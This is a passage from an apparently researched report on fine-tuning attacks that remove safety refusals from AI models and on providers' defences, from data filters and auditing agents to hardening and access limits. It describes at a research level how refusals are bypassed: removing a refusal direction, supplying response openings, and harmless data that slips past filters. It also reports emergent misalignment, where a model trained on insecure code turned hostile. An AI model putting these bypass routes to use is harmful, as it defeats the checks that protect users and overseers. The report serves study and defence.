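The shallowness seems to come from how companies train models to refuse. RLHF scores only what the model writes, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the training has little there to penalise. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that makes harmful text less likely throughout the response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect was 2.7 times that of a standard method, and the resulting models were better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words of a response. Fine-tuning is harder to resist, since an attacker who can change the weights can keep training the model.

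Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests and found one direction in this space that controlled refusal. Removing it led chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions to start complying, and adding it led the models to refuse harmless instructions too.

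If refusal depends on something so simple, a little training could plausibly disrupt it. But Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly, so their work shows that a small change is enough, not whether fine-tuning makes the same change. Later work also suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

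These explanations are compatible, since an internal refusal signal could determine the opening tokens, and the two together would make a fairly thin wrapper. However, all the direct evidence comes from models whose internals the researchers could inspect, so each explanation is an inference when applied to GPT-4. Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks, the work on opening tokens used Llama 2 and Gemma, and finding a refusal direction requires access to a model's activations, which OpenAI's customers never had.

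Experiments on closed-weight models give some indirect support to the idea that jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness. Murphy and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to be more damaging in fine-tuning, though they caution that they had few data points.

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly, is the exception, because researchers demonstrated it on a closed-weight model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. About a fifth of its sampled responses to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were also hostile or dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no such responses to these questions. The effect disappeared when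 the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the model had learned from more than the code itself.

This may help explain how ten or 100 harmful answers can affect requests of every kind, because a model may learn a general way of behaving from a few examples. But the model trained on insecure code still refused harmful requests far more often than models subjected to a fine-tuning attack. Losing refusals and becoming broadly misaligned are different changes, so a test for one can miss the other.

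## Filters and access rules for fine-tuning

### What OpenAI changed after the disclosure

Two papers appear to disagree about whether OpenAI fixed the problem. In the first version of their paper, dated 9 November 2023, Zhan and colleagues reported that their training examples still passed OpenAI's new checks. In a paper first posted on 21 December 2023, Pelrine's team reported that they tried the same dataset and OpenAI's moderation flagged and blocked it.

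The two statements are six weeks apart, so both can be true. OpenAI probably tightened its filter in between, although neither team dates the change. The company was also stricter with GPT-4, rejecting Pelrine's sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples that it accepted for GPT-3.5.

A filter that blocked one dataset did not make GPT-4 safe to fine-tune. Pelrine's team found that most of its attacks got past the filter, and the harmless datasets that had weakened the model's refusals also got through.

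### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can restrict access before a customer uploads anything, as OpenAI did in November 2023 when it limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to its experimental programme. It can also act against individual users. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Safety checks* that it may restrict or block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky. Such checks catch people with a suspicious record and deter those who don't want to identify themselves, but they miss attackers whose accounts look ordinary. They also hinder newcomers, who have no record, and honest researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's.

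Providers can also screen the training data. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scans the uploaded file and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. It tells the customer which kinds of harm the scan found and doesn't charge for the job. When Murphy and colleagues ran their 2025 tests, OpenAI and Amazon filtered training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

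A data filter should catch a file like the one in the GPT-4 study, where every example was harmful. It can do little about harmless examples that happen to weaken refusals. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that privacy rules or contracts may also prevent a provider from inspecting everything its customers upload. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found limits to any filter that judges training examples or answers one at a time.

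Filters can also block harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although it followed every policy, and that nobody would explain why. Another says that the company blocked a dataset a month after the customer had invested time and money in it. These complaints don't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't check whether the data followed OpenAI's policies.

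A provider can also test the finished model, regardless of the data used to train it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many of the model's answers fail in any one category, OpenAI refuses to deploy the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests models between training and deployment. These tests are well suited to catching accidental damage, because a model that has lost its refusals through harmless training should fail them in the same way as one trained by an attacker.

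The test only works if its questions bring out the bad behaviour. One of Pelrine's fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 gave answers graded most harmful to 3.5% of plain requests, and to 80.8% when the team added a prompting aid. That model might well have passed a safety test made up of plain requests.

Safety scores can also change for trivial reasons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found surprisingly large differences in measured safety after changes to the training set-up that shouldn't matter. A model close to the pass mark may therefore pass or fail by luck. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings and random seed. OpenAI seems to have caused the change, and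 a reply said it had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a more thorough check by an auditing agent, a language model that examines the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. The agent detected 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. Some of the attacks it caught had got past both moderation of the data and tests of the finished model. It still had trouble with harmless training that slightly weakens a model.

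Because nearly all customers are honest, a false alarm rate of 1% can mean that most flagged customers are innocent. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is an attack. This share is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are attacks, and the auditor flags 56 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 honest jobs. About 95% of the flagged customers would be innocent, so a provider could not reasonably ban people just because the auditor flagged them. It could use the auditor to choose about 1,000 jobs for a person to review, but would still miss 44 attacks. The number of jobs in this example is realistic. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the service's first eight months.

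OpenAI's last chance to intervene is when someone uses the model. According to its guide, the company may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and stop the request if the answer fails. It may also block a user's access when it is confident that the user has broken its policies. A filter on answers works regardless of how the model lost its refusals, so it is a useful backstop for the measures above. But it slows down honest users, and it has to distinguish a chemist's question from a poisoner's without knowing who is asking.

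### Hardening the model itself

A different approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect on its refusals. The provider does this once, before any customer uploads data, and needs no access to what customers upload. Akram and colleagues combined two earlier methods of this kind. Their training procedure changes the model's weights at each step according to

g = gₛ + λ(gₕ − g̃ₕ)

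Each g is a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The safety gradient gₛ comes from examples of harmful requests with safe refusals. The procedure computes it while disturbing the model's internal activations in the most damaging direction, so that the model learns to refuse even then. The gradient gₕ comes from a batch of harmful answers. The procedure then takes a small trial step towards those answers, as an attacker would, and computes the gradient there, g̃ₕ. If gₕ and g̃ₕ differ greatly, a little harmful training would make fast progress from the current weights. Adding the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, steers the model away from such weights.

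Akram and colleagues combined two earlier methods on the smallest Llama 2 model and then attacked it. Of the defences they compared, the combination produced the least harmful text, as scored by OpenAI's moderation tool. One of the earlier methods alone kept more refusals, at 50%. A provider might therefore have to choose between a model that refuses more often and one whose answers are less harmful when it does not refuse.

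The evidence for this trade-off is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested each version once, on ten prompts, so a refusal rate of 50% means five refusals, with a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. Even if the measured rates are accurate, the version with the best defence lost half of its refusals. Hardening also makes each step of safety training take about four times as much computation, though customers would notice no difference.

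Defences with more testing behind them have also failed. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked open-weight models hardened with two well-known methods, without using any fine-tuning. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the test. The hardened models were also generally worse at following ordinary instructions. Kuo and colleagues argue that these defences protect the refusals but leave the harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker who finds another way round the refusals still gets the answer.

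Some of these attacks require the model's weights, which customers of a closed service don't have. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on hardening to protect open-weight models than against using it as one layer of protection in a closed service. But no one has yet shown that any hardening method can replace the other checks.

### Who should be able to fine-tune

If no check is reliable, providers can still limit which models they offer, and to whom. Kang suggested a "two-tiered approach", as Adams reported in May 2024. The public would get a limited model that could not do the dangerous things his studies had found. Approved developers would get a second model, "a bit more uncensored but more restricted access". He was discussing his group's research on hacking, and fine-tuning complicates the proposal. If the public model has dangerous abilities but refuses to use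 them, anyone allowed to fine-tune it can remove the refusals in an afternoon. The two tiers would stay separate only if the public model lacked those abilities or if only approved users could fine-tune it.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi and six colleagues, argues that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than regulators assume, because its safeguards are as easy and cheap to remove. The brief advises policymakers to focus less on the distinction between open and closed models and more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks.

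The brief is right that fine-tuning easily removed refusals from the models it covers, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but it understates what a company can still do after a mistake. A closed model that allows fine-tuning is less like an open one a year after an attack than on the day of the attack, because the company can respond. OpenAI could change its filter within weeks of the GPT-4 study, monitor what people asked its fine-tuned models, and eventually withdraw them. Meta can't do any of this for a copy of Llama 2 on somebody else's computer.

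Murphy and colleagues argue that releasing any model people can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no refusals. They advise companies to assume that the safeguards will fail completely, test what the model could then do, and release it only if they can make a documented case that it could not cause severe harm.

OpenAI had already run a test of this kind on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on competition exercises in breaking into computer systems. The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated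 below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This test is a better basis for a decision than a count of refusals because it measures what an attacker would gain. But gpt-oss passed because it was not very dangerous even at its worst, and a much stronger model might fail even if it reliably refused harmful requests. A company that followed the advice strictly would have to keep customers from fine-tuning its best models, or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release.

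Access to fine-tuning also has benefits. Kuo and colleagues, whose paper is about breaking defences, begin it by saying that people can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, run them privately and study them. Much of this applies to fine-tuning services too. A customer in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters and says that prompts alone don't keep a personality consistent. Safety researchers also need access. If OpenAI had let nobody outside the company train its models, Zhan and colleagues could not have tested GPT-4, and Betley's group could not have discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

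The law could instead put duties on whoever modifies a model. The European Union's AI Act does this in principle, but under an indicative rule in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original figure is unknown, as it is for GPT-4, the threshold for models in the law's highest risk class is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

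The GPT-4 attack comes nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Three passes through 87,743 tokens make D about 263,000. OpenAI has never published N, so take ten trillion, which is deliberately generous. C is then about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 200,000 times too little. An attacker would need some 70 million examples of the same length to reach the threshold. Even the guidelines' lower substitute, a third of 10²³ for models outside the highest class, is about 2,000 times too high. A job of 340 examples could never qualify, and a threshold based on computation is a poor guide here because removing refusals takes so little of it. The company that made the model keeps its own duties under the Act either way.

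### The position in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's published timeline, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027 and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model trained in the first days of January will be usable for little more than a week unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running on dedicated capacity.

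OpenAI gave developers a commercial reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its email, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. This is plausible, since OpenAI had warned as early as 2023 that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Some customers suspect other motives, and one in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guesses that the company is short of processors. There is no evidence that fine-tuning attacks influenced the decision, but the closure does end such attacks on OpenAI's own service.

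The June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Zhan and colleagues used has almost certainly been shut down, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment on the original model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that version and for every fine-tuned copy of GPT-4, and by November OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them.

Not all other companies have followed. In January 2024 the Stanford brief listed six companies that offered fine-tuning or planned to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. The newest models may not have been included. Murphy and colleagues' 2025 tests covered the strongest models available for fine-tuning, and the only Claude model among them was Claude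 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

Microsoft keeps a separate timetable for the OpenAI models it sells. Under a schedule last updated in February (Microsoft, 2026), new customers had until 31 March to sign up. Existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until the base model retires on Azure and use the fine-tuned models for another year, so these may outlast those on OpenAI's own platform by many months. Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune gpt-oss or any other open-weight model, with no provider to check the data, the finished model or its answers.
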